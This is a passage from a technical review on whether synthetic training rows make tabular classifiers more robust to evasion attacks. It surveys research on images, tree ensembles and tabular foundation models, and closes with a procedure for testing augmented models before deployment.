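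On phishing URLs, the best augmented networks kept their robustness under longer attacks, and those built on TabTransformer, RLN and VIME stayed ahead of the same designs with adversarial training alone. With larger perturbations, the best augmented networks were ahead for every design except STG. These comparisons again favour augmentation because they use the best of six augmented versions, but that can't easily explain TabNet's result. Its augmented version went from slightly behind to far ahead as the perturbation budget rose to 5.

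However, a budget of 5 is too large to be a realistic test of evasion. If columns run from 0 to 1, an attacker can move 25 of the phishing data's 63 columns across their full range, because $\sqrt{25} = 5$. After that many changes, the row may no longer describe the same phishing page, so a model that changes its answer may be right.

### Why robust learning needs more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that a model can need far more examples to withstand attacks than to be accurate. They assume two equally common classes, $y = \pm 1$, and $d$ features. The features follow bell curves with means $y\theta$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, where $\theta$ has length $\sqrt{d}$ and $\sigma$ is at most a constant times $d^{1/4}$. A single labelled example is then enough for an error rate of 1%. If an attacker can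 shift every feature by up to $\varepsilon$, the number of examples $n$ needed satisfies

$$\frac{c\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d} \;\le\; n \;\le\; c'\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

for constants $c$ and $c'$, when $\varepsilon$ is neither very small nor above 1/4. The lower bound takes $\sigma$ to be as large as the assumption allows, and it holds for every learning algorithm.

Suppose there are 10,000 features, each with mean $y$ and standard deviation 6, and the learner sets each feature's weight to the average of $y$ times that feature over the training examples. With one training example, each weight is 1 plus noise with a standard deviation of 6. When the model scores an ordinary new row, the noise largely cancels across the features, so clean accuracy is 99.7%.

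But an attacker can shift every feature against the sign of its weight, which makes the noise in the weights add up. The weights average 4.85 in size, so shifts of 0.25 lower the score by 10,000 × 0.25 × 4.85, or about 12,100, more than the 10,000 the signal adds. Accuracy under attack rises from 28% after one example to 69% after two and 97% after four, because more examples shrink the noise.

Experiments on images support this. On CIFAR-10, Schmidt and colleagues adversarially trained a network that classified all of its training images correctly under attack. On test images, its accuracy was about 87% without an attack but only 47% with one. When they added training data for a network that read house numbers in photographs, clean accuracy stopped improving well before robust accuracy did.

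This argument is weaker for tables. The extra data needed grows with $\sqrt{d}$, which is about 55 for the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image but only 8 for the phishing data and 5 for the loans. The loan data also have 915,000 training rows, yet every augmentation made VIME much more robust there. A shortage of rows can't easily explain that gain, and the synthetic rows may instead have helped training reach a better solution. A shortage is more plausible for the botnet traffic, which has 756 columns and only about a thousand botnet connections for training.

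Schmidt and colleagues show that linear models need even more data to be robust on two-valued features, but a model that first rounds every value back to one of the two options needs no more data for robustness than for clean accuracy. In a table, the constraints already rule out fractional changes to a yes-or-no column.

### Extra images under the two kinds of training

The additional examples don't need human labels. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, used a method called robust self-training:

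1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images.
2. Use it to label a large set of unlabelled images.
3. Train a new classifier on both sets, with a penalty for predictions that change under attack.

They added 500,000 unlabelled images to CIFAR-10 and compared this method with standard training on the same images:

| Training | Extra images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
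| Adversarial | none | 84.9% | 55.4% |
| Standard | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 500,000 | 89.7% | 62.5% |

The extra images improved both clean accuracy and robustness when the training included attacks. With standard training, the same images gave the highest clean accuracy but no robustness. Standard networks on CIFAR-10 usually fail completely under attack anyway, so the images didn't necessarily reduce robustness.

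Carmon and colleagues prove that, in Schmidt and colleagues' model, self-training reaches a robust error of 0.1% with only enough labels for modest clean accuracy. Their guarantee requires 72 times as many unlabelled examples as the number of labelled ones that would otherwise be needed, a factor that doesn't grow with the number of features. In experiments on images of house numbers, using the true labels for the extra images added at most one percentage point. A concurrent study, *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019), found that unlabelled images gave over 95% of the improvement from the same number of labelled ones.

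The method needs more extra data when some of it is irrelevant. If only a share $\alpha$ of the extra data carries signal, the number of relevant examples needed grows by a factor of $1/\alpha$, and the total by $1/\alpha^2$. If a generator produced pure noise half of the time, the method would need four times as many generated rows.

### How generated images came to help

In early 2021, researchers could already improve robustness with extra photographs, but generated images had a poor reputation as training data. Adversarial training also suffered from robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack starts to fall on test images partway through training while it keeps rising on the training images. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) showed that this problem disappears with 500,000 additional training images.

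They also found that the image version of CutMix prevented robust overfitting on its own, but raised the best accuracy under attack only when they averaged the network's weights over the course of adversarial training. Simonetto and colleagues report only final results for their networks, so it is unclear whether robust overfitting occurs on tabular data.

In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) then trained generators on the CIFAR-10 training images alone, so no outside information entered. They labelled the generated images with an ordinary classifier and combined them with the real ones in adversarial training. With a million generated images, the same network reached these accuracies under attack:

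| Generator | Accuracy under attack |
| --- | --- |
| None | 54.4% |
| A bell curve fitted to each class | 55.4% |
| VDVAE (variational autoencoder) | 55.5% |
| BigGAN | 56.0% |
| StyleGAN2 | 58.2% |
| DDPM (diffusion model) | 60.7% |

Images from the fitted bell curves are blurry and unrealistic, but they still helped slightly. Images from the diffusion model helped most. With 100 million of them and a larger network, accuracy under attack reached 66.1%, a record at the time for models trained without outside data.

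These results are no longer current, but work from 2024 and 2025 uses the same approach. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) still describe adversarial training with diffusion-generated images as the leading method and arguably the most effective remedy for robust overfitting. Their experiments on CIFAR-10 use up to 50 million generated images. They improved both clean and robust accuracy further by also training the classifier to match the diffusion model's internal representation of each image.

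### When should generated data help?

Gowal and colleagues give conditions under which training on generated data alone would be as good as training on unlimited real data. Let $X$ be the set of realistic inputs, $f^*$ the true labelling, $f_{NR}$ the ordinary classifier that labels the generated data, and $\mu$ and $\hat\mu$ the real and generated distributions. For a model of limited size, two conditions are sufficient:

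- **Accurate labels.** The classifier is right on every realistic input: $f_{NR}(x) = f^*(x)$ for all $x \in X$.
- **Accurate distribution.** Generated data are as common as real data in every region of realistic inputs: $\hat\mu(W) = \mu(W)$ for every measurable $W \subseteq X$.

A model of unlimited size still needs accurate labels, but two weaker conditions can replace the accurate distribution:

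- **No adversarial examples.** The generator never produces an input $x+\delta$, with $x$ realistic and $\delta$ within the attack budget, for which $f_{NR}(x+\delta) \ne f_{NR}(x)$.
- **Coverage.** The generator can reach every part of the realistic set: $\hat\mu(W) > 0$ for every open $W \subseteq X$.

The blurry images could help because they provide coverage, even though they aren't realistic. In practice, the conditions don't have to hold exactly. With labels from a classifier that was only 74.5% accurate, Gowal and colleagues still reached 58.2% accuracy under attack, compared with 54.4% without generated images.

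Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, bound how much robustness can be lost between synthetic and real data. They define the robustness of a classifier $h$ on a distribution $D$ as the average distance from an example to the nearest point that $h$ gets wrong:

$$\mathrm{Rob}(h, D) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\inf_{h(x') \ne y} d(x', x)\Big]$$

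If the real distribution $D$ and the synthetic distribution $\tilde D$ have the same class shares, then for any classifier,

$$\big|\mathrm{Rob}(h,\tilde D) - \mathrm{Rob}(h,D)\big| \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[\inf_{J}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,x')\sim J}\,d(x,x')\Big]$$

The right-hand side is the conditional Wasserstein distance, where $J$ ranges over all ways of pairing real and synthetic examples of the same class. The distance is the smallest average gap that any of these pairings gives. The bound follows from the triangle inequality. If a synthetic phishing row is 0.5 from the nearest mistake and 0.1 from its real partner, the real row must be at least 0.4 from that mistake.

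The bound can be too loose to be useful on tabular data. If paired rows differ by 0.05 in each of 100 columns, their L2 distance is 0.5, which equals the benchmark's attack budget. The bound also applies only to the average distance from a row to the nearest mistake, and classifiers with the same average can differ in robustness. If every row is 0.6 from the nearest mistake, the classifier resists all attacks of size 0.5. If half the rows are at 0.1 and half at 1.1, the average is still 0.6, but attacks of that size succeed on half the rows.

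To compare generators, Sehwag and colleagues trained a second network to distinguish real from synthetic images while an attacker altered both. The faster this network's accuracy falls as the attacker is allowed larger changes, the closer the two distributions are. The test correctly ranked seven generators by how much robustness transferred from their images to real ones, while standard measures of image quality did not.

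They also found a small example of the effect that Simonetto and colleagues describe. Images from StyleGAN raised an adversarially trained network's clean accuracy from 84.9% to 86.0% but lowered its accuracy under attack from 53.1% to 52.5%. The drop is not much larger than ordinary variation between training runs, and Gowal and colleagues found that StyleGAN2 images increased robustness. Diffusion images raised clean accuracy to 87.0% and accuracy under attack to 60.6%.

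The best data for clean accuracy may differ from the best data for robustness. *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through the Contrastive-Guided Diffusion Process* (Ouyang, Xie and Cheng, 2023) shows this in the same bell-curve model. Suppose one feature has a mean of $y$ and another a mean of 0.3$y$, and the attacker can shift each by 0.2. The ideal ratio of the means in the synthetic data is then 1 to 0.3 for clean accuracy and 0.8 to 0.1 for robustness. Training on the second ratio makes the model rely less on the weak feature. The paper's formula subtracts the attack size from every mean, so it is right only when each mean exceeds that size. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data* (2020) also describes settings where data from a different source improve robustness more than data from the original source.

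### What tabular generators may lack

The benchmark's generators probably fail several of these conditions. Accurate labels are hardest to obtain for loans, since many borrowers who default look almost identical to borrowers who repay. This overlap probably also violates Gowal and colleagues' assumption that realistic inputs within the attack budget of each other have the same label. Accurate labels should be much easier to obtain for botnet traffic and phishing URLs, where ordinary classifiers are accurate. Relabelling the synthetic rows with such a classifier, as Gowal and colleagues did with their images, would be an easy experiment.

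Coverage is doubtful for rare classes, because a generator trained on few botnet connections may miss uncommon types of attack. CutMix is further limited because it only recombines values already in the data. The accurate-distribution condition also fails if many synthetic rows break the domain constraints. And the share of bad loans differed so much between generators that they can't all have satisfied Sehwag and colleagues' assumption of equal class shares.

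The benchmark's lack of a diffusion model may matter most. On CIFAR-10, BigGAN and the variational autoencoder improved robustness by only 1 to 1.6 percentage points, compared with 6.3 for the diffusion model. Gains that small would be hard to detect in a benchmark that trains each network once. Adversarial training with rows from a tabular diffusion model such as TabDDPM would be a fairer test of whether generated data can improve robustness on tables as it does on images.

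## Does the answer hold for tree ensembles and for models pretrained on synthetic tables?

Nobody seems to know yet, because no published study appears to have attacked tree ensembles or pretrained models with and without ordinary synthetic rows. Simonetto and colleagues attacked only neural networks, while many deployed fraud and intrusion detectors are tree ensembles. Tree ensembles and pretrained models are also easy to attack, and training on attacked rows usually helps.

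### Why trees are fragile

A decision tree compares one column at a time with a threshold. Suppose a tree rejects loan applicants with more than five open accounts. Borrower A, who has six, needs to close only one to avoid rejection. The tree treats six accounts the same as sixty because it checks only whether the number is above five.

Standard training also ignores how close the rows are to the threshold. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with ten points and two columns. An ordinary tree splits on the first column because that classifies eight points correctly, but all ten lie so close to the threshold that an attacker can push every one to the wrong side. A split on the second column classifies only seven correctly, but those seven stay correct under attack.

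Their robust trees choose the split with the best worst case. If $S$ is the usual score for a split on column $j$ at threshold $\eta$, and the attacker can change each column by up to $\varepsilon$, the rule is

$$(j^*, \eta^*) = \arg\max_{j,\eta}\; \min_{\|x_i' - x_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} S(j, \eta, \{x_i'\})$$

Only rows within $\varepsilon$ of the threshold can change sides. Trying every arrangement of those rows would take exponential time, so the algorithm approximates the minimum. Chen and colleagues built this rule into XGBoost as well and report much better robustness on real data.

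Combining many trees doesn't remove the problem. If 40 of 100 trees split between five and six open accounts, going from six accounts to five changes the output of all 40.

### Attacks without gradients

A small change to a row usually leaves it in the same leaf of every tree, so the model's output doesn't change and its gradient is zero. Attackers therefore need methods that don't rely on gradients.

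Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, turn the attack into an optimisation problem with one yes-or-no variable for each threshold comparison. A solver finds the smallest change to a row that flips the prediction, or proves that none exists. On handwritten digits, tree ensembles were easier to fool than every other model they compared, including a neural network. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) reports that the exact attack can take up to an hour for a single row. Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020), in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, describe each row by the leaf it reaches in every tree, and search by changing one leaf at a time. This can be thousands of times faster than the exact attack.

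An attacker who can only query the model has to choose the attack carefully. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarev, 2026) measured average accuracy over attack budgets from zero to 0.3 standard deviations per column. On phishing data, XGBoost had a clean accuracy of 0.981. It averaged 0.980 under ZOO, which estimates gradients from small nudges to the input, and 0.362 under Square Attack, a random search. Giving ZOO ten times as many steps made no difference, because the nudges still didn't cross any of the trees' thresholds. Both attacks ignore domain constraints, so some of the rows that fooled the model may be impossible in real data.

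Attackers can also craft rows on a neural network and use them against a tree ensemble. Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026) did this in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, with changes of only 0.01 standard deviations per column. A random forest's accuracy fell from 99.98% to 26.8%, while the network used to craft the rows still got 95.5% right. The forest's scores match those of a model that labels nearly every connection benign.

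This collapse may be due more to the data than to trees in general. The columns include a timestamp and an encoded flow ID, and the attack could change both. If the timestamps have a standard deviation of one day, a change of 0.01 standard deviations is about 14 minutes, which could move a port scan into a period when the network carried only benign traffic.

### Trees under a constrained attack

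The best comparison comes from Djilani and colleagues, who enforced the domain constraints and used three of the benchmark's datasets. They ran CAA with the usual budget of 0.5, although only its genetic search works on trees. The table shows recall before and after the attack:

| Model | Loans | Phishing | Intensive care |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| STG | 66.0% → 52.6% | 93.3% → 56.9% | 77.6% → 63.6% |
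| TabNet | 67.5% → 0.3% | 93.4% → 9.1% | 79.7% → 5.5% |
| Random forest | 64.6% → 27.5% | 95.9% → 48.3% | 49.3% → 11.0% |
| XGBoost | 67.9% → 10.3% | 97.4% → 16.3% | 80.4% → 35.7% |
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7% → 9.0% | 97.1% → 25.2% | 70.7% → 30.8% |
| TabICL | 59.6% → 10.2% | 96.7% → 20.2% | 75.5% → 30.5% |

The neural networks come from the benchmark itself, so STG's 63.6% on intensive-care data supports the higher of the two baselines that Simonetto and colleagues published for STG.

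Both tree ensembles fall between the most and least robust networks on every dataset. But the direct attack overstates the forest's robustness on loans. It left the forest with 27.5% recall, while rows crafted on the VIME network reduced the forest's recall to 6.5%. A direct attack that uses the structure of the trees might lower some of the other figures too.

The random forest looks much weaker than XGBoost on intensive-care data because of its decision threshold. It catches only 49.3% of the deaths even before the attack. The attack shifts both models' scores by about 1.2 standard deviations, according to the bell-curve estimate from the section on thresholds. If the forest's threshold were low enough to match XGBoost's clean recall, its robust recall would be about 36%, almost the same as XGBoost's.

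Other studies don't agree on a ranking either. *Adversarial Example Detection in Deployed Tree Ensembles* (2022) reports that random forests tend to be more robust than XGBoost, which generally predicts better on clean data. Rajhans and Khawarev also found random forests more robust under Square Attack on three of four datasets, but XGBoost was more robust on the fourth.

There is some evidence that boosted trees are more accurate than simpler models on clean data but less robust. Hazard, Resnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of the Mechanics of Information*, compared models on 27 datasets. XGBoost had higher clean accuracy than logistic regression (0.834 and 0.795) but lower accuracy under the stronger of two attacks (0.633 and 0.684). The researchers work for Howso, which has a rival method, but neither of these models is Howso's.

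### Training trees on attacked rows

Kantchelian and colleagues added attacked rows to the training data in each round of boosting, more than 11 million in total. The model became much harder to fool without losing accuracy. However, their fast attack minimised the number of columns changed. Chen and colleagues point out that the resulting model was weaker than an ordinary one against changes measured by the L1, L2 or L-infinity norm. Training against one kind of change can therefore make a tree ensemble more vulnerable to another.

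Rajhans and Khawarev used a simpler procedure. They attacked training rows with Square Attack, added the altered rows to the training set, enlarging it by a quarter, and retrained. On phishing data, XGBoost's average accuracy under attack rose from 0.372 to 0.755, while its clean accuracy fell by only 0.001. A random forest's accuracy under attack rose from 0.184 to 0.340 on network intrusion data but fell from 0.769 to 0.720 on phishing data. That decline may be partly noise, because they used one training run and 300 test rows, and their two baseline figures for the phishing forest differ by 0.024.

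The most realistic study comes from Feedzai, a company that builds fraud detection systems. In *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023) trained a LightGBM model using a dataset of about 34 million online card payments, 1.2% of them fraudulent.

Fraudsters can't directly edit most of the columns in such a model. They choose the amount, time, card and apparent location of a payment, and the bank's software turns these into features such as the total spent on the card in the past hour. If that total is 1,200, reducing the current payment from 100 to 50 lowers it to 1,150. Melo and colleagues therefore attacked the original fields and recalculated the features, using estimates where an exact calculation would take too long. They also asked fraud experts how difficult each change is. On the resulting scale, where all possible changes together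 score 100, a false location scores 4, changing the amount scores up to 26, and switching to a completely different card scores 49.

The adversarial training works as follows:

1. Train the model on ordinary transactions.
2. Attack a sample of the fraudulent ones, 5% in the final experiments. The search tries many values for every field and makes the change that lowers the fraud score most, until it reaches the cost limit.
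3. Replace those transactions with the attacked versions, still labelled as fraud, and continue boosting.
4. Repeat until performance on attacked validation data stops improving.

Melo and colleagues measured the area under the ROC curve up to a false positive rate of 1%, the range that matters when investigators can check only a few alerts. Adversarial training prevented a performance drop of about 30% under moderate attacks. Under the strongest attacks, the ordinary model did no better than random guessing. On unattacked transactions, the adversarially trained models did 4% to 7% worse. A change in the decision threshold can't explain these results, because the measure covers a range of thresholds.

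Training with a larger attack budget didn't always make models more robust. The model trained against changes costing up to 30 points, not enough to switch cards, withstood small attacks better than models trained with larger budgets. The costs are only illustrative, and the test attacks were simulated, so real fraudsters might find changes that the search doesn't cover.

### What about ordinary augmentation?

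All of these studies added rows that an attack had chosen because they fooled the model. SMOTE, CutMix and CTGAN don't choose rows that way, so the gains don't carry over to them. Raj and colleagues oversampled rare classes by copying rows before training their forest, but they didn't train one without the copies for comparison.

CutMix preserves each column's distribution within each class. A tree's first split depends only on those distributions and the class shares, so CutMix should barely change it. It can affect later splits, which depend on combinations of columns. CTGAN can generate values in the gap between two classes, which could move a split threshold closer to the real rows of either class. Any augmentation that makes the attacked class more common can also lower the decision threshold of a tree ensemble, as it does for a neural network. Whether these effects are large enough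 to change robustness is an open question.

### Attacking TabPFN and TabICL

TabPFN and TabICL, the models pretrained on synthetic tables, use the user's labelled rows as context. Djilani and colleagues gave them at most 10,000 context rows, although the loan data have 915,000 training rows. They drew several context samples and kept the one with the best MCC on validation data. The attacker had full access to the weights and the context but could alter only test rows.

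In the introduction to their paper, robust recall on loans is 8.5% for TabPFNv2 and 10.2% for TabICL, compared with 52.6% for STG, the most robust specialised model. (Their main table gives 9.0% for TabPFNv2.) Differences in the decision threshold explain little of this gap, because at STG's clean recall, the bell-curve estimate of robust recall is still only about 12% for TabPFNv2 and 14% for TabICL.

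The pretrained models aren't unusually weak, though. They did better than four of the five specialised networks on loans, and better than XGBoost and three of the five networks on phishing URLs. The phishing figures would probably be lower under a longer attack, since robust recall more than halved when the genetic search went from 50 to 200 generations.

An attacker who can train an ordinary network on similar loans doesn't need TabPFNv2's context. Rows crafted on VIME, which uses no context, reduced TabPFNv2's robust recall on loans to 9.9%, close to the 9.2% reached with rows crafted on a copy of TabPFNv2 that had the exact context. Recall stayed higher when the copy had a different sample of 10,000 loans (32.6%) or only a tenth of the context (46.0%).

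Adding real rows to the context had no consistent effect on robustness. As the context grew from 1,000 to 10,000 rows, TabPFNv2's robust recall fell sharply on the loan dataset but tended to rise slightly on the other two.

### A defence that changes only the context

Djilani and colleagues also adapted adversarial training to these models, changing the context while leaving the model's weights the same. They divide the context into five parts, use four as context, and attack rows in the fifth. The attacked rows replace the originals and keep their correct labels. They repeat this for each part, making up to 20 passes through the whole context. Each attack starts from the original row, so changes never exceed the training budget of 0.3.

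For TabPFNv2, robust recall against the full attack changed as follows:

| Defence | Loans | Phishing | Intensive care |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 9.0% | 25.2% | 30.8% |
| Context rows attacked with CAA | 41.2% | 69.4% | 51.5% |
| Context rows attacked with the gradient method only | 14.7% | 25.9% | 42.5% |
| Weights retrained on rows attacked with CAA | 12.0% | 31.2% | 31.1% |

The introduction gives the starting point on loans as 9.9% instead of 9.0%, but this hardly affects the result. TabICL improved by similar amounts, and the AUC of both models fell by at most 0.4 percentage points on any dataset. TabTransformer, the best adversarially trained network on loans, was still well ahead at 69.9%.

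Testing a defence only with the attack used to build it can greatly overstate its robustness. With context rows from the gradient method alone, TabPFNv2 kept a recall of 94.7% on phishing URLs against that same method, but only 25.9% against the full attack.

### Is synthetic pretraining to blame?

These results show that a model can learn from millions of synthetic tables, predict well on real data and still be easy to attack, but not that the synthetic tables caused the weakness. Djilani and colleagues didn't test TabPFN or TabICL without synthetic pretraining, and the specialised models differ from these two in design and in how many real rows they use. TabNet, which was trained only on real rows, was even easier to attack on all three datasets.

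Pretraining also differs from augmentation because none of the synthetic tables contains extra examples of loans or phishing URLs. A closer test of augmentation would be to attack the model before and after adding SMOTE or CTGAN rows to its context, but no one seems to have tried this.

*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) found that TabPFN scored higher than XGBoost on average under every "attack" it tested. This need not contradict the poor results, because the attacks corrupted the training data or transformed the columns, and none searched for a small change to one test row. TabPFN also scored higher on the clean data.

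The word "robust" causes similar confusion in the names of newer models. Peroni, Le and Sheinin (2025), in *Robust Tabular Foundation Models*, continue TabPFN's training on synthetic tables that it handles badly. Their adversary doesn't alter any rows. It adjusts the settings of the table generator, such as the number of columns or the share of categorical ones, to increase

$$\text{gap} = \text{TabPFN's loss} - \text{lowest loss among the baselines}$$

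Subtracting the loss of baselines such as XGBoost, CatBoost and random forests keeps the adversary from choosing tables that no model could learn. After training on about 90,000 extra tables, TabPFN's average normalised AUC on the TabArena benchmark rose from 0.903 to 0.930. The successor, *RAD-TFM* (Peroni, Le and Sheinin, 2026), keeps the synthetic tables similar to real ones from a chosen field, such as healthcare or finance, and also improved TabICL V2. Both papers measure performance on unaltered rows, so neither shows whether the models resist evasion attacks.

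Comparing TabPFN before and after its training on extra synthetic tables could still help answer the question about synthetic pretraining. Both versions are the same network, and clean AUC improved after the extra training. Running CAA on both with the same context would show whether the model also became easier to attack.

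## How should an augmented model be tested before deployment?

Compare the augmented model with the same model trained without synthetic rows. Set both to the same false-positive rate and attack each one separately. A single pair of scores isn't enough, because a moved threshold, a lucky training run or a weak attack can make augmentation look better or worse than it is. The following procedure guards against these errors:

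1. Write the acceptance rule before training. It should name the attacked class, the columns an attacker can change, the domain constraints, the attack budget and the largest acceptable loss of robust recall. A team that picks the limit after seeing the results can always find one that the model meets.
2. Set real rows aside before fitting the generator, or it will learn from the test rows and pass on what it learned. Keep one set for choosing thresholds and another for the final test, both with the real class proportions, because precision and MCC depend on them.
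3. Train three versions of the model: on real rows, on real rows with class weights, and on real plus synthetic rows. The weighted version reveals how much of any change comes from the class shares alone.
4. Repeat this with at least five random seeds, and refit the generator each time. Otherwise the result describes one trained model and one synthetic table.
5. Look for collapsed models. Reset the threshold of any model that flags nearly everything or nothing, and reject it if its MCC stays near zero.
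6. Compare AUC, which shows whether the model ranks rows better, and MCC, which shows whether its decisions are better.
7. Set every model to the same false-positive rate on the validation rows, so that no model gains recall just by raising more alarms.
8. Attack each model with gradient and search methods that enforce the constraints, and measure robust recall at the threshold from step 7.
9. Repeat the attack with smaller and larger budgets and with longer searches, since a ranking at one setting may reverse at another.
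10. Report the differences between matched models with confidence intervals, and apply the rule from step 1.

### Building a fair comparison

The class weights in step 3 should reproduce the class shares of the augmented training data. If the attacked class makes up a share $p$ of the real rows and $p'$ of the augmented data, each real row of that class needs the weight

$$w = \frac{p'\,(1-p)}{p\,(1-p')}$$

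If 12% of the real rows and 50% of the synthetic rows belong to the attacked class, and each batch contains equal numbers of real and synthetic rows, the combined share is 31% and the weight is about 3.3. All three versions should also get the same tuning effort, number of updates and total batch size. Otherwise the augmented model might perform better only because it trained for longer.

The test set needs enough rows of the attacked class, because more training runs cannot make up for having too few. If the true recall is 0.8, the standard error of the measured recall is 0.02 with 407 test rows, the number of botnet connections in the benchmark's test set, but 0.15 with seven.

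Collapsed runs belong in the results even though the team would never deploy them. If two of ten augmented runs collapse and none of the unaugmented runs do, leaving those two out hides a drawback of augmentation.

### Choosing the false-positive rate

The right false-positive rate depends on what each kind of error costs. If a model's probabilities are accurate, flagging a row pays when its probability of belonging to the attacked class exceeds

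$$\frac{c_{\text{FP}}}{c_{\text{FP}} + c_{\text{FN}}}$$

where $c_{\text{FP}}$ is the cost of a false alarm and $c_{\text{FN}}$ the cost of a miss. If missing a default costs five times as much as refusing a good borrower, the lender should refuse anyone with a default probability above 1/6. Baviskar (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, also recommends thresholds based on costs, but the formula there has the cost of a miss in the numerator. That would put the threshold at 5/6 and let most defaults through.

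Training on synthetic rows can distort a model's predicted probabilities, so the same threshold may give two models different false-positive rates. It is safer to use the cost calculation only to set the threshold for the model trained on real rows, then choose thresholds for the other models that match its false-positive rate.

The attack also has to use the new threshold. Many attack programs count a row as evading the model once its predicted probability drops below 0.5. If the real threshold is 0.2, these programs will stop while the model still flags the row. Adding log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, to the model's log-odds fixes this by moving the threshold to 0.5 without changing how the rows are ranked.

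### Attacking each model afresh

Altered rows that fooled the old model are a poor test of the new one, which may have different weak points. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences by studying how each one worked and building an attack for it. The defences' developers had already tried to design such attacks themselves.

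He et al. recommend giving the attacker full access to the model, because this shows how vulnerable the model is in the worst case. An attacker who can only send queries will usually do less damage, but if a model withstands only that kind of attacker, its robustness depends on its weights staying secret.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, suggest several checks for detecting a weak attack. A larger budget should never make the attack less successful, and an unlimited budget should let it succeed on every input. For tabular data, the second check needs an exception, because columns that the attacker can't change may protect some rows at any budget. Carlini and colleagues also recommend counting an input as robust only if it survives every attack, which avoids the problem with AURORA's averaged score.

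Rows altered to fool the old model are still useful as extra starting points for attacking the new one. The team can start one search from the original phishing URL and another from the version that fooled the old model. It can also test the old model this way, using rows that fooled the new one. If searches from the altered rows succeed much more often, the ordinary search was too short.

The attack should enforce the constraints while it runs. In the intrusion-detection test by Silva and colleagues, BoundaryAttack got every connection it attacked classified as benign when it could ignore the constraints. When a program repaired the categories and whole numbers after the attack had finished, only 12% were still classified as benign. A search that enforced the constraints from the start might have found more valid rows.

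For the budget sweep, He and colleagues distinguish attacks with a fixed budget from attacks that look for the smallest change that works. The second kind can produce the whole curve in one run. If the smallest successful changes the attack finds for five detected URLs are 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, the model still catches at most two of the five at a budget of 0.5 and at most one at 0.8.

### Measuring the uncertainty

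A test result depends partly on chance, both in which rows ended up in the test set and in how the model was trained. Baviskar addresses the first by computing bootstrap intervals for the drop in a credit-default model's AUC under attack, which was about 10.6%. A bootstrap redraws the test rows many times with replacement and recalculates the result each time. But if it always uses the same trained model, it doesn't measure how much the result would vary between training runs.

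Comparing two models on the same rows reduces the first kind of uncertainty. Suppose that, of $n$ attacked-class rows, only the weighted model still catches $b$ after the attack and only the augmented model still catches $c$. The difference in robust recall and its standard error are

$$\frac{c-b}{n}, \qquad \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

With 2,000 phishing URLs, $b = 300$ and $c = 200$, the difference is −0.05 with a standard error of 0.011. If the two models' robust recalls are 0.52 and 0.47, treating the results as independent would give a standard error of 0.016.

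To measure the second kind, the team calculates the difference separately for each seed and looks at how much it varies.

### A worked decision

All numbers in this example are invented. A company wants to add synthetic rows to the training data of its phishing filter. It has 2,000 phishing and 20,000 legitimate URLs for the final test and trains each version five times. Its rule has two parts. Recall must rise at a false-positive rate of 2%, and the 95% interval for the change in robust recall must stay above −0.03. The averages are:

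| Training data | False-positive rate, default threshold | Recall → robust recall, default threshold | AUC | MCC at 2% false positives | Recall → robust recall at 2% false positives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real rows | 1% | 0.72 → 0.41 | 0.980 | 0.78 | 0.80 → 0.52 |
| Real rows with class weights | 4% | 0.88 → 0.64 | 0.980 | 0.78 | 0.80 → 0.52 |
| Real and synthetic rows | 5% | 0.91 → 0.63 | 0.983 | 0.80 | 0.83 → 0.47 |

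At the default thresholds, recall rises from 0.72 to 0.91 with the synthetic rows, and robust recall rises from 0.41 to 0.63. Class weights alone produce most of the gain in recall and all of the gain in robust recall. At equal false-positive rates, the augmented filter catches slightly more ordinary phishing URLs and fewer altered ones.

The five runs show whether the loss could be chance:

| Robust recall at 2% false positives | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 |
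| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real rows with class weights | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Real and synthetic rows | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Difference | −0.05 | −0.03 | −0.08 | −0.02 | −0.07 |

The average difference is −0.05. The standard deviation of the five differences is 0.0255, so the standard error is 0.0255/√5 = 0.0114. With five runs, the 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors to each side of the average, from −0.082 to −0.018. Including the uncertainty from the test rows widens the interval only slightly.

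The gain in clean recall is also real, at 0.024 with an interval from 0.017 to 0.031. The filter therefore passes the first part of the rule but fails the second, so the company rejects it. The company can instead keep the model trained on real rows and move the threshold to the 2% point, which gives the same results as class weights.

A different company might reasonably accept the same filter. If a share $q$ of phishers alter their URLs to evade it, the augmented filter catches more phishing overall when 0.024(1 − $q$) > 0.05$q$, or when $q$ is below about 32%. But this share may grow once phishers learn that altered URLs get through.

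### When the generator also supplies the attack

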